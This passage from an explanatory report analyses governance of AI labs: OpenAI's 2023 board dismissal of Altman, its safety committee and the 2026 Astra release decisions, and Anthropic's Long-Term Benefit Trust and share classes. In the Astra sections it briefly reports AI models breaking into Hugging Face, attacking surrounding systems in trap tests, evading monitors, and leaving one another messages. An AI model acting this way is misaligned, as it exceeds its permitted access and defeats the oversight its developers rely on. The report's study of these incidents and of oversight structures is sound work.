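| Protection of the post | No dismissal for doing the job; stronger in Germany | Ban on interference by supervisors | Removal needs the board's approval |
| Who controls pay | The organisation | Boeing | The bank, under the supervision of a board committee |
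| Power | Advises | Decides on the FAA's behalf | Challenges and reports to the board |

The rules for British banks deal most directly with pay. The pay of risk staff must not depend on the results of the business they check, so a risk officer should not earn a larger bonus by approving more loans. A board committee must also oversee the pay of senior risk officers.

None of these laws controls promotion. A data protection officer may hope to become head of legal affairs, or a Boeing representative may want to lead the next aircraft project, and their employers still decide who gets those jobs.

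## OpenAI's nonprofit board and safety committee

Most overseers inside a company have to persuade someone more senior to act, but a board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's founders gave that power to a board that had no fiduciary duty to investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

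### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote out OpenAI's directors, who chose their own successors. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

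Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the following year, as Legum (2026) recounts in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*. The subsidiary could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft committed about $13 billion on these terms without getting a board seat.

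Few overseers have had more formal power than OpenAI's nonprofit directors, who could dismiss the chief executive for any reason without investors being able to reverse the decision. But in November 2023, three of the six directors were OpenAI executives, including Altman, the chief executive. The other three were part-time and learned about the company mainly from the people they oversaw. The company also ran its models on Microsoft's computers and depended on investors for the money to build new models.

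### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, four directors voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the policy researcher Helen Toner; and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

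The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no example. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.

Over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. Murati wanted him back too, and on Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

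Many employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman did not get his board seat back at first and accepted an investigation into the events that led to his dismissal.

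### The reasons that came out later

Much of the directors' case became public only because Musk sued. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning the nonprofit mission, and former directors and executives testified under oath in the lawsuit. Musk had reasons to embarrass OpenAI because he runs a competing AI company, xAI, but the witnesses faced penalties for lying.

Sutskever testified in 2025 that before the dismissal he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati.

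Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model and blamed him for a "culture of lying", according to a news report reposted by SarkariForms.

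If their testimony is accurate, Altman got around an overseer by misreporting what the lawyers had said. That is a more serious charge than the board's phrase about candour suggested. It is also worse than arguing for skipping a safety review, because a board cannot oversee a chief executive whose account of the review is false. The Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side called as an expert on nonprofits, told the court that no board could accept such conduct. He was assuming that Musk's lawyer could prove the facts.

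When that lawyer told Altman that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

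The investigation that Altman had accepted ended in March 2024. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's board had hired, concluded that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board was entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it to. OpenAI published only a summary. The finding about safety is hard to reconcile with testimony about a skipped safety review, unless the lie concerned the directors more than the model's safety did.

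### Why the board lost

One explanation is that money and loyalty outweighed the board's legal power. Directors can replace a chief executive, but they cannot make anyone work for the successor. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its researchers and in technology that Microsoft already had a licence to use. Once Microsoft offered the staff jobs, they could leave together and carry on much as before, and the nonprofit's directors would have been left in charge of very little. One former employee testified that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", which was a reason to want him back even for someone who believed every accusation against him.

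The other explanation is that the directors were at fault. They gave one sentence of justification to several hundred people whose savings depended on the company, and the successor they appointed did not support their decision. WilmerHale found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever himself testified that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. If the directors had given Altman notice and a chance to reply, as the law requires for governors of the Federal Reserve, they would also have had a documented case to show the staff.

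The directors had some reason to say little and move fast. Detailed accusations might have led to a lawsuit and exposed the executives who had supplied the evidence. A warning would have given Altman time to organise his supporters.

The actions of Sutskever and Murati are the best evidence on which explanation is right. Sutskever had written the memo against Altman and Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, so they knew the case better than anyone, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. A fuller public statement would have told them nothing new, so it probably would not have saved the board by itself. But they changed sides when OpenAI was already collapsing, and it might not have collapsed so quickly if other employees had known on Friday what Sutskever and Murati knew.

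The directors made their position worse, but it was already weak. To remove a popular chief executive for good, they would have needed a successor whom the staff would follow and enough money and computing power to survive the dispute. OpenAI's founding documents provided neither, so Microsoft didn't need a formal right to override the board.

### A safety committee with Altman on it

OpenAI's next attempt at board-level oversight was the Safety and Security Committee, announced on May 28, 2024, two weeks after the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned. Its members were Altman, the chief executive, and the directors Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and report to the full board (Fortune, 2024), which meant Altman was helping to review processes he was responsible for.

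In August Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee. In its announcement, OpenAI still listed Altman as a member of the committee and described its job as making recommendations.

After the 90-day review, the safety committee proposed in September 2024 that OpenAI turn it into an independent oversight committee of the board, and the company agreed. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Peters reported for The Verge that neither Altman nor Taylor was on the new list of members. According to The Decoder, the committee, together with the full board, could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

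heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how a committee made up entirely of OpenAI directors could be independent, and contrasted it with Meta's Oversight Board, whose members hold no other position at Meta. The comparison is fair but incomplete. A committee of directors can use the board's own authority over the company, whereas an outside panel has only the powers that a company chooses to give it. Altman's departure made the committee more independent of management. It did not make it independent of the board, where Altman still had a vote.

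### The agreements with Delaware and California

OpenAI also wanted to change the structure that had worried investors in 2023. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also examining it, as OpenAI has its headquarters there. In 2025, after discussions with both, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

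OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation without the old caps on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. The two attorneys general obtained written commitments in return for not objecting.

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation a special class of shares with the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the agreement does not describe that power as "sole", so other shareholders could have it too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or give any other shares a vote in electing directors. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the special shares.

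Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, still thought the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. But its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the commitments a substantial improvement on the original plan and this rule the most important of them.

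The agreements also give someone outside OpenAI a reason to notice if the company weakens its overseer. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the safety committee's authority. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, a San Francisco court can settle disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement on its own. "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit," Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025). None of the safety teams that OpenAI dissolved had this kind of outside protection. However, the agreement requires only notice for a change to the committee's powers, so an attorney general who disliked the change would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

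### What the committee can stop and what it sees

The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company. It can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns ranged well beyond existential risks and could include a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

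The committee's power over training is less certain. The California agreement explicitly lets it halt releases, but not training. The agreement also lets it oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", and promises a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. Read broadly, these terms would let the committee forbid a dangerous training run. The agreement defines the approval right by reference to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers. The uncertainty matters because a model can do damage before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

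Management briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. If executives kept an alarming test result from the board, he would not see it either.

A clause about resources could fill that gap. It requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, models and research that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use the clause to get its own engineers, who could rerun tests and question the teams that built a model.

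In its September update, however, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it announced were mostly for grants and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Without staff, a committee of part-time directors has to rely on the summaries it receives.

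### Who sits on the committee

The Foundation's board chooses the committee's members from among its own directors. The agreements named Kolter as the first chair and require that the chair never be a director of the company. They give members no fixed term and no protection against removal from the committee. If nobody has left since the 2024 changes, the committee looked like this after an appointment in September 2026:

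| Member | Background | Role on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning | Observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, formerly at Sony | Director |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Non-voting observer |

The two full boards overlap more. Until Christiano arrived, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company. Because the Foundation's directors can appoint and dismiss the company's directors, nearly all of them in effect held that power over themselves. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

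Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. D'Angelo, for example, runs a company whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. The Foundation's own stake in OpenAI had grown to nearly $200 billion by September 2026, so halting an important model could reduce the money it has for charity. The rule about considering only the mission forbids committee members to weigh that loss, but directors who also plan the Foundation's grants may find it hard to ignore.

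The agreements required the Foundation to have, by late October 2026, a second director who served only on its board, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded a nonprofit research group, and advises the US government on testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government job he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

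Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants a compliant overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He also wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify.

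### The training pause and the Astra models

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to slow down its own research. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let the runs resume one by one under tighter controls. Separately, it was developing a model called Astra that was unusually good at hacking.

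OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on catastrophic risks, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to hold back development of such a model until it has suitable safeguards. The main decisions followed within two months:

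- On August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It slowed Astra's development and told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- On August 18 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.
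- On August 28 it restarted that run.
- On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model, and said its safeguards were good enough for release.
- On September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.
- Later in September it decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

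*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of AI development over safety concerns. Smaller experiments and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to research. The new monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

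OpenAI used the time to strengthen Astra's safeguards. In tests that set traps based on the Hugging Face break-in, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier model.

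On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed other, less reassuring results. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and when testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The decision to release Astra therefore required judgment, and OpenAI had no settled standard to apply. Its framework said the company would write down the safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without doing so. The company was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's staff built the safeguards, and the company announced that they were sufficient 25 days after first saying it could not rule out the danger. An independent committee is most useful for a decision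 like this, in which a company judges its own safeguards without a settled standard.

### What is known of the committee's part

No public document shows what the committee did about the pause or about Astra. The committee is not mentioned in OpenAI's August 18 account of the pause, in *Path to Astra* or in the safety overview published with the model. Outsiders do not know whether the committee asked for the pause, approved the restart on August 28, voted on the release or was told in May that models under test were leaving one another messages.

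Public sources describe the committee's role only in more general terms. In July OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. After Astra's release, TechCrunch described the committee as having the final say on new models, in a report relayed by InternetUA. TechCrunch also reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his views.

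The best evidence that the committee uses its power predates these events. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. At other times it had asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back. That is more than most overseers inside AI companies can show, but he did not describe the models or the reasons in any publicly available detail. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

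The missing information matters because the pause could have come about in very different ways. Executives may have decided on it themselves and told the committee afterwards. That would show that OpenAI's current leaders were willing to accept a costly delay in August 2026, soon after an embarrassing incident and with the government watching, but their successors might not be. If the committee insisted on the pause over the executives' objections, OpenAI has a check that can work even when management wants to go ahead. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same question, since OpenAI presented it as the company's own choice.

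OpenAI has some reasons to keep the committee's work confidential. Executives may speak more frankly to a committee that keeps their briefings private, and details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. The attorneys general can also ask about the committee at their regular meetings with OpenAI, and may know much more than the public does. But the public learned of the two earlier delays only because Musk sued. OpenAI could state when the committee reviewed Astra, what it decided and what conditions it set without revealing how to misuse the model. It could do so in the report on its mission that the restructuring agreements require it to publish at least once a year, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to list in that report each time the committee had used its authority.

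In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, addressed a letter to the safety committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that Korbak and Balesni had worked with outside safety experts within the company's rules at the time, and that Wang had opened a sensitive executive email by accident and reported it within minutes. They denied leaking information about Astra-style models to the press. They warned that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

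The letter gives only the researchers' side, and a company may have good reasons to dismiss staff who mishandle confidential information. But a part-time committee without its own staff depends on researchers like these, directly or through their managers, to learn what is going wrong. The 2025 agreements do not mention dismissals, but they let the committee oversee OpenAI's safety practices, which could include how the company treats employees who report risks.

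## Anthropic's trust and its power to elect directors

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the OpenAI company, but most of the people who choose those directors also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, a separate group called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. It has up to five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders gained control of most other shareholder votes. The founders can also overrule the trustees if enough employees agree.

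### How the trust works

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. It is a purpose trust, so it serves an aim instead of holding property for named people. That aim is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust owns a special class of Anthropic stock, called Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The stock pays no profits and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

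A trustee who thinks Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model cannot order anyone to stop. She can try to persuade the directors the trust elected, and if they refuse, she can ask her fellow trustees to replace them. If the new directors had a majority on the board, they could then block the release or dismiss the chief executive.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The short terms make it easy for them to drop a colleague who is careless, but also one who annoys the others. Trustees own no shares, so they lose no money if the company gives up a profitable product. OpenAI's safety committee is less insulated from the company's finances, since its members also help govern a foundation that owns part of OpenAI.

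According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees can renew their terms without limit and must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone new. The committee cannot veto the appointment, but Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on it, so management can learn of an unwelcome candidate in time to object.

The founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who proposed an AI safety hotline, called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). By October 2026 only one of the original five remained, so the founders had less direct influence on the trust's membership. However, the newcomers were chosen by the original trustees or by successors whose own selection traced back to them.

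### Late appointments and empty seats

Under the 2023 plan, the trust's share of the board would grow in stages and reach a majority within four years. The trustees used their new power slowly, and several of them left:

- In December 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, left the trust. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, left in April 2024.
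- In May 2024 the trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent.
- In May 2025 it elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The following month Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, became the first new trustee since the launch.
- In February 2026 Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board. In April the trust elected Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and its directors became a majority.
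- In May 2026 Kreps resigned, and the majority was gone.

The trust therefore had three of its five trustees from April 2024 to June 2025. Its majority on the board lasted about a month. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a guide by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the seat that Kreps left was still empty on October 7, 2026. The writer presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest.

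Anthropic met its four-year deadline, but it could have given the trust a majority sooner. An earlier version of its certificate of incorporation made the timing depend partly on the board finding that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. By November 2024 the company had raised $13.7 billion. Under a clause like this, the overseer has to wait for a decision by the board it is supposed to reshape.

The trustees were responsible for the vacancy after May 2026, since only they could fill the seat. They may have had trouble finding someone who understood a large AI company and had no ties to its customers, suppliers or rivals. But the board's decisions mattered more than usual during those months, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and rewrite its charter.

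Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The other two trustees were Fontaine and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. New trustees need a majority vote of the existing ones, so a 2–2 split could keep the last of the five places empty.

### Three votes against three

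The vacancy changed the arithmetic on the board. Before the offering, the seven seats belonged to three groups of shareholders:

| Who elected the directors | Directors in October 2026 | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of common stock | Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) | 2 |
| Investors with voting preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi | 1 |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | 3, with one seat empty |

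Suppose management asked the board to approve the release of a risky model while the seventh seat was empty. If the three directors elected by the trust voted against it and the other three voted for it, the vote would be tied 3–3. The charter let the chief executive break a tie, so Dario Amodei would approve his own proposal. If the seventh seat were filled by someone who agreed with the trust's other directors, the proposal would fail 4–3.

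Because the seat was empty, the trust's directors would have had to win over a founder or the investors' director to stop the release, while management needed no support from the trust's directors.

The tie-breaking rule would not apply to a vote to dismiss Amodei, because it excludes matters in which the chief executive has a conflict of interest. If he voted as an ordinary director, a 3–3 tie would leave him in office, since a motion needs a majority. If he recused himself, the trust's three directors could outvote the other two.

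Nothing suggests that the board split this way in 2026, and directors do not have to vote with the group that elected them. Razavi might have opposed a reckless release because it could ruin the investors she represented. But although the trust had the right to control the board, for at least four months it could not be sure of winning a vote there.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's founders control the company but own an unusually small share of it. Dario Amodei held only about 2% in the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Selling stock to the public would have further reduced the founders' voting power. In September the company asked shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders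 Ahead of IPO*.

Anthropic filed its plans with the US financial regulator on October 26. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
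| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote covers most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders' single Class F share always outweighs all the Class A shares combined, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, the seven founders hold roughly a tenth of the company and more than half of the general vote.

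A majority of the founders, normally four of the seven, decides how to use the Class F share. If they deadlock, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, so a proposal favoured by 60% of Class A votes would pass. Public investors therefore have real influence only when the founders are deadlocked.

The offering also ended the preferred shareholders' right to fill a board seat. The general vote now fills that seat, so the founders gained control of a third seat while the trust kept its four. By Zinner's account, Amazon and Google together hold about 28% of the stock after the offering, but their Class N shares give them no say in who sits on the board.

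Zinner, describing the final prospectus of November 2026, adds that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Without that approval, the seat could stay empty, and the trust's directors would again hold only three of six occupied seats.

The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

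Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, that Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the Class F share is gone. Someone who bought most of the Class A shares could win only the seats open to the general vote, and would have to wait for some of those terms to end.

### The earlier rule for overriding the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained board seats. Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct it.

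The blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause from the earlier charter that set out two routes. As of late 2025, overriding the trust required one of these:

- at least 85% of the general voting power, leaving out non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares;
- at least 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, which went to early investors, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

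Under the 85% route, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could protect the trust by withholding their support. Amazon and Google could not use non-voting shares to help reach the threshold. This addressed an early fear that a large investor might buy enough stock to overthrow the trust, install managers who cared more about profit, and sell the stock at a higher price.

The other route needed agreement between founders and investors, who had different interests, so neither group could remove the trustees alone. If the seven founders held equal numbers of shares, six of them would have had to agree, because five would control only 71% of the founders' shares. Two groups of investors would also have had to agree.

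The post's author was unsure whether this clause was the override Anthropic had described or whether the real one was in the trust agreement, which was still secret. The charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 supports the second possibility, at least for that version, because it let shareholders convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Any way to override the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, as loops reasoned.

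For three years, outsiders had trouble judging the trust's power because they could not read the rules that limited it. As late as October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque and said Anthropic had not disclosed its rules. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

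### Founders and employees together

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust under the new structure. The founders cannot do so alone, even with 50.1% of the general vote. Mowshowitz's summary of this override gives no percentages for either group. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very difficult to change because several parties must agree.

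Even without the percentages, the clauses show a change in whose support the founders need to override the trust. Under the earlier charter, they needed the support of investors, whose main interest was their money. They now need employees, who know more about the models and may have joined Anthropic because of its mission. But employees also work for the founders, who influence their pay and promotion.

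Employees vote through Class E stock, which has no economic value. Rijo reports that they lose it if they go to work for a rival. In a crisis like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, Anthropic employees who carried out such a threat would lose their formal vote, although the threat itself might make the trustees back down.

The percentage of employees required would matter a great deal. With a bare majority, the founders could win even if nearly half the staff were opposed or undecided, whereas an 85% requirement would let a sizeable minority of worried safety researchers protect the trust. About 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter against its board, which would be enough under either rule.

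### A dispute after the offering

Suppose that in 2027 all seven seats are filled and the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei because they believe he is about to release a model without adequate safeguards. The founders believe the safeguards are adequate.

The board dismisses the chief executive by 4–3, with the trust's four directors voting to dismiss him and the three directors elected by the general vote supporting him. He can remain a director without the board's permission because he holds one of the seats that the founders control. He also seems to keep his place in the founders' company unless the board dismissed him for cause.

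The founders then call on the shareholders. They have 50.1% of the general vote, but even with the support of every other Class A shareholder, they could elect only three directors. Shareholders do not appoint the chief executive, so they cannot vote to reinstate him. Adding seats would not help either, because the trust's directors must make up a majority of the authorised board.

Even if the public shareholders sided with the trustees and every Class A holder other than the founders voted for new directors in the three remaining seats, the founders would still win. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

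So far the trustees have won. The founders' remaining option is to overrule the trust, and they need the employees to do that. The dismissal stands if the employees stay neutral, but if they support Amodei as strongly as OpenAI's staff supported Sam Altman, the founders could change the trust's powers and get a board that would reappoint him.

A split among the founders could also protect the trustees. If only three of the seven wanted to fight, they could not direct the Class F share, and its votes would follow those of the Class A shareholders. Jared Kaplan, for example, might think as a co-founder that his old colleague should return, but as the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 he might also have had doubts about such a release. The plan spreads the founders' power among people who may disagree, though they have worked together since leaving OpenAI in 2020.

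Timing would also matter, because four directors can dismiss a chief executive in one meeting, while the founders would need time to organise a staff vote. The trustees could use that time to publish their evidence and find a successor whom employees would accept. OpenAI's directors did neither in 2023, and Sam Altman was reinstated as chief executive within five days.

### For and against the override

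An override protects the company from the trustees, who choose their own successors and can serve indefinitely. Shareholders don't elect them. If three or four trustees became incompetent, fell under someone's influence or adopted a mistaken theory of AI risk, they could keep electing like-minded directors for years, and without an override nobody could correct them.

The trustees could also do harm while trying to act responsibly. Removing the leaders of a frontier AI company might drive away the people who know how to control its models. Employees would often see this risk sooner than trustees who work elsewhere. Requiring the employees' agreement also means the founders alone cannot dismiss every criticism from the trust.

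The objection is that the founders are among the people the trust most needs to check. As long as they control the general vote, outside shareholders cannot remove them. Only directors elected by the trust can form a majority without them, so in practice only the trust can replace the chief executive against the founders' wishes. An override that the founders can start therefore weakens the trust most in a dispute with the founders, the kind of dispute it exists to handle.

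This power can have an effect even if the founders never use it. Trustees who expect to lose a vote of founders and employees may choose directors whom the founders like, or advise a director to drop an objection. Outsiders would then see a board that rarely disagreed with management, but no override.

How well the override works as a safeguard depends on whether employees would judge the dispute for themselves. Their shares may be worth millions of dollars, and a public fight could quickly reduce that value. They would also hear the founders' side from managers they see every day, while the trustees, who have no role in daily management, would have less chance to make their case.

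Anthropic could keep a way to remove bad trustees with less risk to the trust. It could require the founders to state a serious reason, give the trustees time to answer it in writing to all staff, and hold the employees' vote by secret ballot. Alternatively, a court could decide whether a trustee had done something that justified removal. The trustees could still lose under either change, but it would be harder for the founders to take advantage of a moment of panic to remove them.

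The founders' share also protects the trust from outside investors who want Anthropic to put profit first, because they cannot buy control while the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. The founders and trustees each make the other harder to challenge as long as they agree about the company's mission. If they disagree, public shareholders cannot settle the matter, even though they own much of the company.

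### Choosing directors and deciding on safety

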